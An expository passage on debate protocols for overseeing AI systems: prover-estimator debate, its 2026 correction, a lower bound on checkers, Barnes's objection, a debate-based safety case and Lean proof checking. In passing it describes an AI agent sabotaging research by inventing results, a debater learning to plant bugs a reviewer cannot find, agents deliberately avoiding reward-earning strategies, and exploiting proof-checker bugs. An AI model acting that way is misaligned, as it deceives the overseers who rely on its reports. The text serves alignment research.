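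Bob must solve the dual program, which has one constraint for every sensitive set, but he does not have to judge any studies. Ten subclaims have 1,023 non-empty sets, which a computer can list instantly, but 99 subclaims have about 6 × 10²⁹, which is too many to list. For a majority vote, Bob can use the formula *k*/*m* instead of listing the sets. For an arbitrary aggregator, even checking whether any change in the answers would affect the conclusion can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true.

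This restricts which aggregators are practical, but only mildly, because everyone agrees on the aggregator in advance and can choose one whose weights are easy to calculate. Bob also doesn't need the optimal weights. The proof that he catches a false answer works for any weights that give each sensitive set a total of at least 1 and add up to no more than ρ overall. In a weighted vote, he can divide each supporting study's votes by the number of votes that would overturn the result. In the example with the large trial, these weights add up to 6 instead of 5, which is slightly less efficient but just as sound.

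The judge must also be able to check Bob's calculation, because a dishonest Bob could claim that an honest Alice's step is too sensitive. For a vote, the check takes one division.

### When studies share an error

Studies often rely on the same methods, so a flaw in one may be present in many. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, describes an extreme case in which all the pieces of evidence are wrong together with probability ε and are otherwise all correct. Checking any one piece reveals only its error rate, ε. If the errors were independent, a majority vote among many pieces would almost never be wrong, but here it is wrong with probability ε no matter how many there are. Weaker correlation also limits the benefit of adding evidence. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.01, even a billion pieces of evidence are worth no more than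 100 independent ones.

The post criticizes Brown-Cohen and colleagues' earlier method of making arguments stable, which relied on independent evidence. This criticism does not affect the proof that Bob catches false answers. The definition of stability allows errors to coincide in any way, and an error rate of ε in the conclusion is within the bound of ρε. If Alice gives false answers about many studies for the same reason, Bob is more likely to pick one of those answers.

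Like doubly-efficient debate, the protocol offers no protection if the people who answer the final questions share the error. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving described debate as a faster way to evaluate a very large computation built from human judgements. If biased judgements would make the full computation wrong, debate will reach the same wrong answer.

Antidepressant trials show how convincing such an error can look. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) traced 105 trials from the FDA's records to the journals. The FDA considered 53 of them positive, which is the narrowest possible majority and gives ρ = 53. Only 77 trials reached the journals. Of these, 52 were positive, and another ten looked positive because their published reports left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the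 main outcome for a secondary one. A reader of the journals would therefore count 62 positive trials out of 77, which gives ρ = 62/24, or about 2.6, and makes a very fragile majority look very robust.

For the newer drugs that Turner and colleagues studied, relying on the journals would even reverse the answer. Six of the 15 negative trials remained unpublished, and two were published as positive, contrary to the FDA's verdict. That leaves 17 apparently positive trials out of 24, with ρ = 3.4. Alice could defend "most trials were positive" within a limit of 4, although only half of all 30 trials were.

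Whether Bob can stop Alice depends on which trials the judge has agreed to count. If the question is about all trials, a list that omits the six unpublished ones is not a valid split, and Bob can use the FDA's records to show that they are missing. Psychotherapy trials have no comparable register, as de Vries and colleagues point out, so Bob might only suspect that some were missing. The two misreported trials cause a problem at the final step, because anyone who reads only the published article will agree with Alice. That person would also need to see the FDA's review.

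## A code change whose bugs nobody can locate: a debate scored by probabilities

A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which other programmers review before they accept it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how debate could train an AI system to write good ones. Alice writes the change, and Bob reviews it and says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes the step that calls a library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can settle this by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the change.

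The debate works because Bob knows where the fault is. Brown-Cohen and Irving give a harder example, a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't locate them, and the author probably can't either. If Alice divides the function into ten blocks and claims that each is correct, Bob has to guess which claim to attack. Doubly-efficient debate would avoid the problem by making Alice explain every piece of the code in full. The sampling protocol from the drug example would reject the split, because a single faulty block overturns the conclusion.

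Bob knows that each block is probably fine but the whole is not, and prover-estimator debate lets him say so. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published it in June 2025 and revised it in July 2026 with Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun.

### The rules

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob never argues and never chooses what to discuss next. In the revised version, a debate runs as follows:

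1. Alice answers the question, here by claiming that the change works. Bob gives the probability that it does. A trusted random draw turns this probability into "yes" or "no", and Alice earns a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the subclaims one at a time, and a random draw turns each estimate into "true" or "false". He may take the earlier draws into account.
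4. The aggregator combines the *q* draws into an outcome, which is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Alice gains if the outcome differs from Bob's estimate of the claim in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one of the subclaims, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's estimate of it.

After *d* splits, Alice names the direction of Bob's error one last time and a person judges the remaining claim. A fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, supplies any details the person needs, so she can't adapt them to the dispute. At each stage after the opening,

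Alice's reward = weight × direction × (outcome − Bob's estimate)

where the direction is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The person's verdict serves as the last outcome. Bob receives the negative of whatever Alice earns.

The weights grow by a factor of ρ at each stage. With d splits, the opening draw has weight 1/ρ^(d+1), the first split 1/ρ^d, and the human judgement 1. For ρ = 2 and d = 3, the weights are 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

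### One faulty block among ten

Suppose exactly one of the ten blocks in the giant function is faulty and neither debater has any idea which. Alice claims the function works. Bob is sure it doesn't, perhaps because he has seen it crash, so he gives her claim a probability of 0 and she gets no opening reward.

Bob now has to estimate the chance that each of the ten blocks is correct, and these estimates must be consistent with his estimate of 0 for the whole function. If he gave each block 90% regardless of the earlier draws, all ten would come out correct about 35% of the time, and Alice could profit by saying that his estimate for the function was too low. He avoids this by making each estimate depend on the earlier draws. He gives the first block 90%. As long as every block so far has come out correct, he gives the second 8/9, the third 7/8, and so on, down to 0 for the tenth. Once a block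 has come out faulty, he gives all the later ones 100%. Exactly one block then comes out faulty every time, so the function never works and Alice earns nothing from the comparison.

She then picks a block, to which Bob gives a 90% chance overall of being correct. If she says that this is too low, then before weighting she gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that the block is correct and loses 0.9 the one time it is faulty, so her average gain is zero. Saying "too high" reverses the signs, so it also averages zero.

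Alice may split the block into ten parts and hide the fault among them in the same way. Bob then gives each part a 99% chance of being correct, or 99.9% after a third split. A person inspects one part from the third split. Alice gains 0.001 if it is fine and loses 0.999 if it is faulty, which happens in one debate in a thousand. On average, Alice gains nothing by claiming that the function works, even though nobody has found the bug.

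### Why Alice can't beat the estimates

Real code is rarely so uniform. Alice may know that blocks that handle dates fail more often than others. If Bob gives them the same 90% chance of being correct as every other block, she can keep picking them, say "too high" and increase her score. To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to show that Bob can always remove such opportunities without doing much more work than Alice.

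They use a notion called indistinguishability. A test *f* is any efficient calculation, possibly one that consults Alice, that takes a question *x*, a set of answers *z* to the subclaims and Bob's probabilities *h*(*x*), and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every such test,

| average of *f* with the true answers − average of *f* with answers drawn from *h*(*x*) | < δ

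The averages are over the questions that come up in training. Bob may still be wrong about individual blocks, as he was about the faulty one, provided that none of Alice's tests can detect his errors on average.

The proof builds such a Bob by online gradient descent, a method that repeatedly makes small corrections to reduce the current error. Bob might begin by spreading his probability evenly. If some test, such as "pick the date-handling block", separates his estimates from the truth by δ or more, he shifts his probabilities a little to reduce the gap. He then adjusts them so that none is negative and they add up to 1. He repeats this until no test separates his estimates from the truth by that much.

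A standard theorem about gradient descent limits the number of corrections to at most a constant times 2^q/δ², no matter how many tests Alice has. Bob's final strategy is therefore a short list of tests and corrections. Given a new pull request, he applies them in order, consulting Alice's strategy wherever a test requires it.

Alice can profit in a split if Bob's estimate of the claim is off or if his estimates of the subclaims are off. Indistinguishability limits each source of profit to δ, so she earns less than 2δ per split. To keep her total profit from such errors below η over *d* splits, δ must be about η/2*d*. Bob then needs a circuit of size

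O(*q* · 2^(3q) · *n* · *d*² / η²)

where *n* is the length of the question and each gate may consult Alice. The powers of 2 arise because *q* subclaims can be true or false in 2^q combinations. The number of corrections grows with 2^q, each correction adjusts 2^q probabilities, and writing out Bob's full distribution adds another factor of 2^q.

This is why a split must have few subclaims. The factor 2^(3q) is 32,768 for five subclaims, about a billion for ten, and about 10⁸⁹ for 99 studies of a drug. In the example with one faulty block, Bob had a simple rule for his estimates and could have handled any number of blocks, but the proof has to work for every strategy Alice might use.

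### What an honest Alice earns

If Alice and Bob are both honest, Alice receives only the opening reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). Completeness means that Bob can't lower her reward below that by lying. This requires her argument to be stable, with a ρ no higher than the one used to set the weights.

Suppose Alice's change works and she supports it with a majority vote of five tests. Four of the tests really show that the change works and the fifth doesn't. Two of the four would have to fail to overturn the majority, so ρ is 2. Bob lies and says the change has only a 40% chance of working, an error of 0.6.

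To make his estimates of the tests fit this lie, Bob can pretend that in 60% of cases a random two of the four good tests fail. Each good test then appears to fail 30% of the time, so his error about each is 0.3. No other way of lying would let him stay consistent with smaller errors on all four. If the next two levels have the same form, his errors shrink to 0.15 and then 0.075, at which point a person judges the claim. Bob can also stop lying at an earlier stage, but then his new estimates contradict his old one:

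| Stage at which the truth comes out | Bob's error about the claim | Weight | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 0.6 | 1/8 | 0.075 |
| Second split | 0.3 | 1/4 | 0.075 |
| Third split | 0.15 | 1/2 | 0.075 |
| Human judgement | 0.075 | 1 | 0.075 |

Bob loses 0.075 by lying, wherever he abandons the lie. The lie also lowers Alice's average opening reward from 0.0625 to 0.025, but adding Bob's loss brings her total to 0.1, so he would have done better to be honest.

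Bob can also tell the truth about a claim and lie about its parts. When an honest Alice says his estimate of a true claim is too low, his lies about the parts make the claim come out false too often, and she loses. Her loss is at most ρ times his largest error about a part. But the next stage has ρ times the weight, so she recovers at least that much by picking the part with that error.

Without stability, this argument fails. Suppose the giant function and all ten of its blocks are correct. Bob can respond exactly as he did to the faulty function, giving it a probability of 0, each block 90%, and the parts 99% and 99.9%. His first estimate is as wrong as possible, but his error has shrunk to 0.001 by the time a person checks anything. Alice scores 0.001 instead of 0.0625, so Bob does better by treating correct code as faulty. Barnes's main objection to the protocol concerns honest arguments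 of this kind.

Completeness also requires a solvable decomposition, in which Alice can correctly answer the main question and every subclaim that could come up. She needs these answers to find the part on which Bob is furthest from the truth and to say in which direction he is wrong. If Alice reproduces working code from memory but can't tell which of its tests are sound, she does not meet this condition, even though her change is fine.

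In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving explained why the theorem needs it. Algebraic techniques can rewrite a problem to spread the evidence over a great many subclaims, which would make almost any argument stable. But the debaters might then be unable to answer any of the subclaims.

### The theorem

The main theorem covers questions with short certificates for both answers and has two parts:

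- **Completeness.** Suppose the decomposition is solvable for at least a share 1 − γ of the questions, and stable for at least a share 1 − γ. Then some strategy available to Alice earns her an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least a share 1 − 2γ of the questions, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob of the size given above against whom she earns, on average over the questions, less than P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

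Soundness requires neither a stable nor a solvable decomposition, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by splitting her claim into fragile or unanswerable parts.

A second theorem describes what happens when both debaters play well. It uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a strategy and the follower chooses the best reply. Alice has to lead because the proof constructs Bob from her tests, so her strategy must be fixed first.

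The calculation is short. Take the honest reward, 1/ρ^(d+1), as one unit. If solvability and stability each fail on at most a share ε of the questions, an honest Alice averages at least 1 − 2ε units. An Alice who answers a share γ of the questions wrongly averages at most 1 − γ units, plus the profit η that Bob's imperfect estimates leave her, which the theorem sets to ε units. The equilibrium is only approximate, and each player may be up to α, or less than ε units, short of the best result. Allowing for this on both sides gives

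γ < 2ε + ε + 2ε = 5ε

Alice therefore answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. If ε is 1%, that is more than 95%.

How much work this saves depends on ρ. Since η is ε/ρ^(d+1), the size of Bob's circuit grows with ρ^(2d), while the number of claims at the bottom of the tree is q^d. For deep trees, Bob has less work than someone who checks everything only if ρ² is smaller than *q*. Five subclaims per claim and a ρ of 2 just meet this condition. But with three levels and ε at 1%, the formula gives a circuit size of about four trillion times *n*, ignoring the constant factor, for a tree with only 125 claims at the bottom. As with doubly-efficient debate, the theorem describes how the work grows, and nobody could use its Bob as written.

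### The 2026 correction

Brown-Cohen and colleagues report an error in the first version's main theorem in a footnote to the July 2026 version. The first version defined stability using the conditional probabilities that Bob states for each subclaim given the earlier draws. The revision uses each subclaim's marginal probability, its overall chance of being true.

The ten correct blocks show that Bob's conditional error can be much larger than his marginal error. When the first nine come out correct, Bob gives the tenth a probability of 0 of being correct, so his conditional estimate is as wrong as it could be. But this happens in only one debate in ten, and his marginal error about the block is 0.1. On average, Alice can gain only from the marginal error. A definition based on conditional probabilities can therefore make Bob's lies look easier to punish than they are.

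The corrected results are slightly weaker. In the first version, the circuit size contained 2^(2q) instead of 2^(3q), and the equilibrium theorem guaranteed correct answers on more than a share 1 − 4ε of the questions. But the rewards now grow more slowly. Each stage originally had 8/ε times the weight of the one before, a factor of 80 if ε is 0.1.

A larger loss is the first version's method for making arguments stable. It applied to questions for which every human judgement in the argument had many independent pieces of supporting evidence. Alice would replace each judgement with a majority vote among *s* such pieces, an idea from John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Each piece had to be right with probability at least 1 − ε/4*n*, whatever the others indicated. The first version proved that, with enough pieces, any such argument could take a form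 in which errors at least halve at each level, which corresponds to a ρ of 1/2.

The construction does not appear in the revised paper. It could not meet the new definition, because that definition allows errors to coincide, so a vote's ρ is never below 1. Votes can still be stable in the new sense, as in the drug example, but a vote at the bottom of the tree does not lower ρ at the levels above. If a conclusion depends on ten steps that must all hold, its ρ is 10 however many witnesses support each step.

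The old method was also unsafe when the evidence was not independent, because the debate would support whatever false conclusion the vote reached. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that no number of questions to human judges could establish independence, and they left open how a judge could recognise it.

### Right on average

The soundness theorem holds on average over a distribution of questions. If ε is 1%, Alice may be wrong about nearly 5% of pull requests, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that those mistakes are spread evenly. If 2% of the changes affect how users log in, she could be wrong about all of them. A company that trained a system this way would therefore have good reason to trust most of its code, but not a specific part such as the login page. The later sampling protocol by Li and colleagues has a guarantee that applies to each question separately.

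Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspect that this type of protocol can't avoid some averaging. Bob's estimates are good because they match the truth across many pull requests, just as a forecaster's 90% can be accurate only over many forecasts. A single function either has a bug or doesn't, so the only "correct" probability for it is 0 or 1.

### Whether training finds this Bob

Nobody can run the gradient descent in the proof, because each correction requires the true answers to the subclaims, and finding those may take exponential time. The proof shows that a short list of corrections exists, but training would have to find it, or something equally good, from the rewards alone.

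Bob's corrections also fit only one version of Alice. When training changes her, she may learn new tests that beat the old Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that her rewards come from debates in which he responds to her nearly as well as he can. To produce the estimates, they suggest using the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words "true" and "false" after reading each step, or sampling its answer several times.

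The rewards may also be noisy. Lechner and colleagues found that both wrong verdicts and slight errors in the assumed model of the problem can disproportionately harm learning through debate. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's task is also harder if the people who judge the final claims are inconsistent. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner gave the example of people who tend to find negatively worded claims improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can word them to exploit this bias. If Bob predicts the biased judgements, his estimates become inconsistent and Alice takes advantage of that. If he keeps his estimates consistent, she leads the debate to a claim on which the person judging disagrees with him. Irving replied that it may be possible to find protocols that withstand some kinds of systematic error.

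### What happens if Alice knows more than Bob

Bob's ignorance has been harmless so far because Alice shares it. Another commenter asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Suppose she has planted a bug in the seventh block, and Bob gives every block 90% as before. Alice picks the seventh and says his estimate is too high. If the next split makes the bug obvious, she scores 0.9 × 1/4, or 0.225, more than three times what she would score for honest, working code. The scoring rule rewards her for Bob's mistake even though she exposed her own bug, so in training she would learn to plant bugs that he can't find.

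Irving replied that the theorem assumes both debaters have the same abilities, for instance because they are copies of one model. He said any result of this type needs a guarantee that "B knows what A knows", and added that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or context. Identical copies would not be enough without that access, as the login program with the hidden prime factors showed.

Part of this assumption could be tested before training. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a study of debates about code and logic, recommends checking whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the benefit in its debates came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals barely changed the accuracy of the labels. On tasks like these, one good code review may achieve most of what a long debate would. The protocol's many rounds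 are meant for changes where the reviewer can't name the fault in a single message, but it is also hardest to check whether Bob knows as much as Alice on those changes.

### How a safety case would use the protocol

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes how a developer might one day use such a theorem in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the paper's example, an AI company uses an agent for its own AI research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It hands over something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by inventing results.

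The developer must defend four claims: that training has brought the agent close to the equilibrium of the debate game, that an agent at equilibrium is mostly correct, that continued training keeps it mostly correct after deployment, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. Because the fourth claim allows for some errors, it is compatible with a guarantee that holds only on average. The sketch's argument is that even if every remaining error did as much harm as possible, sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent's error rate allows.

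In its forum version of the sketch, UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) says that to reward the right behaviour, debate needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and exploration guarantees. Exploration guarantees are evidence that the agent is not deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn it more reward. Nobody yet knows how to obtain them. One proposal, which uses the structure of prover-estimator debate, is for the developer to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that the two had not been holding back.

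Stability supports the second claim. The sketch treats debate as a practical substitute for judging every branch of the argument. But training reaches only an approximate equilibrium, so debate reproduces a slightly distorted version of that process. The developer must show that small distortions don't make its answers false, but the sketch's box for this evidence is empty.

According to a footnote in the sketch, the protocol "will simply return no answer" to unstable questions. The rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a month later don't include this option, so Alice always says yes or no. If her argument is unstable, the correct answer may earn her no more than a false one, and training then gives her little reason to prefer it. The developer would see her average reward fall below the honest level of 1/ρ^(d+1), which would warn them that something is wrong but not show which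 answers to discard. To make the protocol behave as the footnote describes, the company would have to add a check that withholds answers whose arguments are too fragile, such as Bob's test of Alice's split in the sampling protocol.

The sketch also proposes to debate each finished research paper *n* times and to use it only if it passes every time. Repetition removes bad luck in the random draws. It helps much less if the paper is one of the few percent of cases where the trained debaters go wrong, since they may make the same mistake each time.

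Its open problems include finding a way around the stability assumption. One suggestion is to reward honesty, which may be easier to ensure than correctness. Another is to convert an unstable computation into a stable one with nearly the same outputs. The vote among independent witnesses was a method for this conversion, and the corrected paper does not replace it.

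## A proof in which every step must hold

A single wrong sign can ruin a mathematical proof, however many of the other steps are right. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, and three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard mentions this in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about computer-checked mathematics.

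Barnes and Christiano call an argument conjunctive if all its parts must hold. A single error breaks such an argument, whereas a two-thirds majority of studies can withstand many. Both the sampling protocol and prover-estimator debate have trouble with conjunctive arguments, and a cleverer way of sampling would not help.

### The sensitivity of "all must hold"

Suppose the claim "this proof is correct" depends on *n* steps. If all of them hold, reversing the answer to any one step changes the conclusion, so each step is a sensitive set by itself. These sets do not overlap, so each can have a weight of 1, and the fractional block sensitivity is *n*, the maximum for an aggregator with *n* subclaims.

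Now suppose that step 7 is wrong and the others are right. The conclusion is "incorrect", and the only way to change it is to reverse the answer to step 7 and no other. This is the only sensitive set, so ρ is 1. If three steps are wrong, the only sensitive set consists of those three, and ρ is again 1.

The rule "at least one must hold" gives the same two values in the opposite cases:

| Rule | Correct answers to the subclaims | Changes that reverse the conclusion | ρ |
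|---|---|---|---|
| All must hold | All hold | Any single answer | *n* |
| All must hold | One fails | Only the answer about that one | 1 |
| At least one must hold | None holds | Any single answer | *n* |
| At least one must hold | One holds | Only the answer about that one | 1 |

The sensitivity expresses the difference between universal and existential claims as a number. It is 1 when one example settles the question, by refuting a universal claim or proving an existential one. It is *n* when no such example exists and the conclusion depends on every subclaim.

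In the sampling protocol, if Alice says that a proof fails only at step 7, Bob knows to check step 7, so a false accusation never survives. But if she says that every step is right, Bob has *n* steps to check and no reason to prefer one. Low sensitivity does not make an example easier to find, though. A factor of RSA-2048 would give Alice a ρ of 1, but the factor would be just as hard to find.

Adding proofs helps less than adding studies. Suppose Alice has three separate proofs of a theorem, with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 steps, and her conclusion stands if at least one of them is correct. Overturning it requires an error in every proof, so every sensitive set contains at least one of the 1,000 steps in the shortest proof. Giving each of those steps a weight of 1 satisfies the dual program, and no weighting that satisfies it has a smaller total, so ρ is 1,000, the same as if Alice had presented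 only the shortest proof.

### Cutting the proof in half

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that every question in the class they study can be naturally broken down recursively. A transcript of *T* steps is correct if its first and second halves are both correct. Each half splits in the same way, and after log₂ *T* levels only single steps remain.

Each split looks harmless. It has two subclaims that must both hold, so ρ is 2, well below the limit of 4 in the drug example. But the cost of the debate depends on all the levels together:

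ρ^d = 2^(log₂ *T*) = *T*

Splitting into ten parts instead gives a ρ of 10 and log₁₀ *T* levels, and the result is again *T*.

A proof with 1,048,576 steps needs 20 levels of halving to reach a single step. If exactly one step is wrong and Bob chooses at random, each run has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of reaching it. Catching the error with 99% probability takes about 4.8 million runs, and each run requires asking a person a question. Asking about every step once would take about a million questions and would certainly find the error.

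In prover-estimator debate, this difficulty makes an honest Alice's reward very small. Her reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), which for this proof is about one two-millionth of the weight on the final human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare their protocol with a simple recursive debate in which Bob challenges subclaims at random. With *q* subclaims per split, Bob needs about *q*^d of these simple debates to catch a single flaw, while their protocol needs only about ρ^d debates to give a useful training signal. When every subclaim must hold, ρ equals *q* and their protocol loses this advantage.

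### A lower bound for any checker

In October 2026, Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can avoid this drawback. Their proof combines the judge and an honest Bob into one checker. The checker has access to the whole tree of subclaims, can exchange any messages with Alice, and can choose each question based on earlier answers. But it can determine whether a claim at the bottom of the tree is true only by querying the human-judgement oracle.

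Suppose every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ when the answers are correct. If the checker is to reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the oracle's answers are, the number of questions *m* must satisfy

*m* ≥ (1 − 2ε) · ρ^d

For the proof with 1,048,576 steps and an error rate of 1%, this is about 1.03 million questions, or 98% of the steps.

The argument is simplest for a proof whose *T* steps are all correct. The probabilities that the checker asks about each step add up to at most *m*, so for at least one step the probability is at most *m*/*T*. Suppose that in a second world people would reject that step but judge everything else as before. The proof is wrong in this world, but Alice can behave exactly as she did in the first. The checker can detect a difference only if it asks about that step, so its chance of accepting the proof differs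 between the two worlds by at most *m*/*T*.

With 100 questions, that difference is about one in 10,000. A checker that nearly always accepts the correct proof will therefore nearly always accept the wrong one too.

For other aggregators, changing one answer may not overturn the conclusion, so the proof needs a set of answers that together would overturn it and that the checker rarely asks about. At the top split, the weights that define fractional block sensitivity give a way to draw a random sensitive set that includes each subclaim with probability at most 1/ρ. On average, such a set receives at most 1/ρ of the checker's questions, so at least one sensitive set receives no more than that. Repeating the argument inside each subclaim in this set lowers the bound by another factor of ρ at each level, so after *d* levels the share is at most 1/ρ^d.

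### What the lower bound leaves open

The theorem assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. If every step of a proof depended only on whether the same lemma is true, one answer would settle every step, however large the tree was.

The black-box assumption is more restrictive. In the second world, people reject one step while accepting everything else, including steps that differ from it only in wording. Real judgements are more regular, and a protocol that exploited this regularity might need fewer questions. However, Li and colleagues doubt that the known techniques for opening a black box would work on human judgement.

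Treating Bob and the judge as one checker makes their task easier than in a real debate, so the bound also holds for real debates. But *m* then includes the questions Bob answers by predicting what a person would say. The theorem is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where Bob goes through all *T* steps and the judge asks a person about only one. An AI system has enough computing power to go through a million steps, but could hardly go through a trillion.

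The bound also applies to a fixed tree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that an honest Alice needs only one stable decomposition, even if all the others are fragile. For example, she might replace a long proof that a number is composite with a factor and a short multiplication. Many theorems have no known replacement of this kind.

Finally, in the theorem, Alice can use any strategy, and Bob knows only what he learns from the oracle and from her. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on her computing power.

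### Barnes's objection

The 2020 post on obfuscated arguments described a judge who can't tell which of two long arguments is honest. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that this had always been a completeness problem. The 2020 post had not claimed that soundness was out of reach, because a judge can get it by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes praised the technical work but did not think the protocol solved the original examples, and called the paper's title "a bit misleading". Jacob Pfau replied that if only completeness was at stake, most people who knew about the problem should still regard the new result as a significant advance.

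Barnes also observed that the first version's definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs. The 2026 definition lets a proof qualify with a ρ of 2 per split, but this helps Alice little, since ρ^d is still *T*. Barnes thinks the real requirement combines stability with compactness, and more of one can make up for less of the other. Whether an argument meets that requirement depends on how quickly exploring the tree produces evidence about who is lying.

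Barnes would prefer a protocol that can detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough to find a flaw in it. Debaters who know the relevant mathematics understand the proof of a primality test this well, because they can quickly see whether a proposed lemma is correct. They would accept that a prime which divides *a* × *b* must divide *a* or *b*, and they would object if someone left out the word "prime", because 4 divides 2 × 6 but neither 2 nor 6. But they know nothing that would let them determine whether RSA-2048 has a factor below some number *X*.

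A Bob with this ability could handle the million-step proof by repeatedly halving it. If it contained an error, he would pick the half with the error 20 times in a row, and a person would then check the one remaining step. The lower bound does not rule this out, since Bob would be using knowledge that the theorem does not give him. It is not yet known how the judge can tell that Bob has the ability. In another comment, Barnes proposed trying to construct an obfuscated argument about primality testing, to see whether something makes this difficult. If so, the reason might help a judge decide which long arguments to trust.

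Brown-Cohen and Irving had already conceded part of this in their post, where they called stability "required for usefulness, but not for safety". If Alice knows only fragile arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects them, because it can't distinguish them from fragile arguments for false answers. Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment in his reply.

The distinction between safety and usefulness is reasonable for a single debate but less reassuring for AI development as a whole. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified with arguments that are small or robust enough to verify through debate. Developers who want AI systems to make those decisions will have to supervise them in some other way, and the safety of debate won't make that other method safe.

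### Handing the mathematics to a proof checker

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that some claims may depend on every subclaim being correct, as in mathematics, while others rest on a lot of noisy evidence, as in much of science. If so, a protocol could require formal proofs for the mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. The debaters would write the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them.

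Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer. The computer must still check every step, but each takes very little computation. Computer checking also avoids the lower bound, because the rules for checking a step are public and nobody has to ask a person about it.

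The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how long such a proof can be. The hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, has a real part of 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code, made with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

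No group of referees could have checked that many pages quickly, but computers needed only hours. Sutherland recorded the results on the day of the release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One checking program, con-leche, checked all 1,468,418 declarations (the definitions and theorems that make up the proof and the libraries it uses) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 12 working years. A second program, written independently, also accepted the proof, taking 28 minutes on 80 threads. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

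For claims of this kind, Alice supplies a formal proof and a program checks it, so the judge doesn't need a debate. This restores completeness for fragile arguments, but only if Alice can produce the proof. Only about 45% of the papers that OpenAI released in October came with any Lean code, so requiring it for every mathematical claim would have excluded more than half of them.

The checking programs can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs that people found, with the help of AI models, in Lean's own checker and in others during 2026. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner, who created the checker con-leche, had not seen any agent attempt this without being told to. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory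 is consistent. Running several checkers also helps, because a proof that fails at even one necessary step would have to get past all of them.

### What a formal proof leaves to people

Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one people care about. Buzzard's post on Xena gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. But natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would come to light. A misstatement that happened to be true would be more dangerous, because a correct proof of it would pass every check.

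A paper and its Lean code can also differ without anyone hiding it. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a judge who saw only that the code passed the checks could easily be misled.

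People have little to read for the Riemann hypothesis, because the formal statement takes one line and uses terms from Mathlib that experts have examined carefully. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

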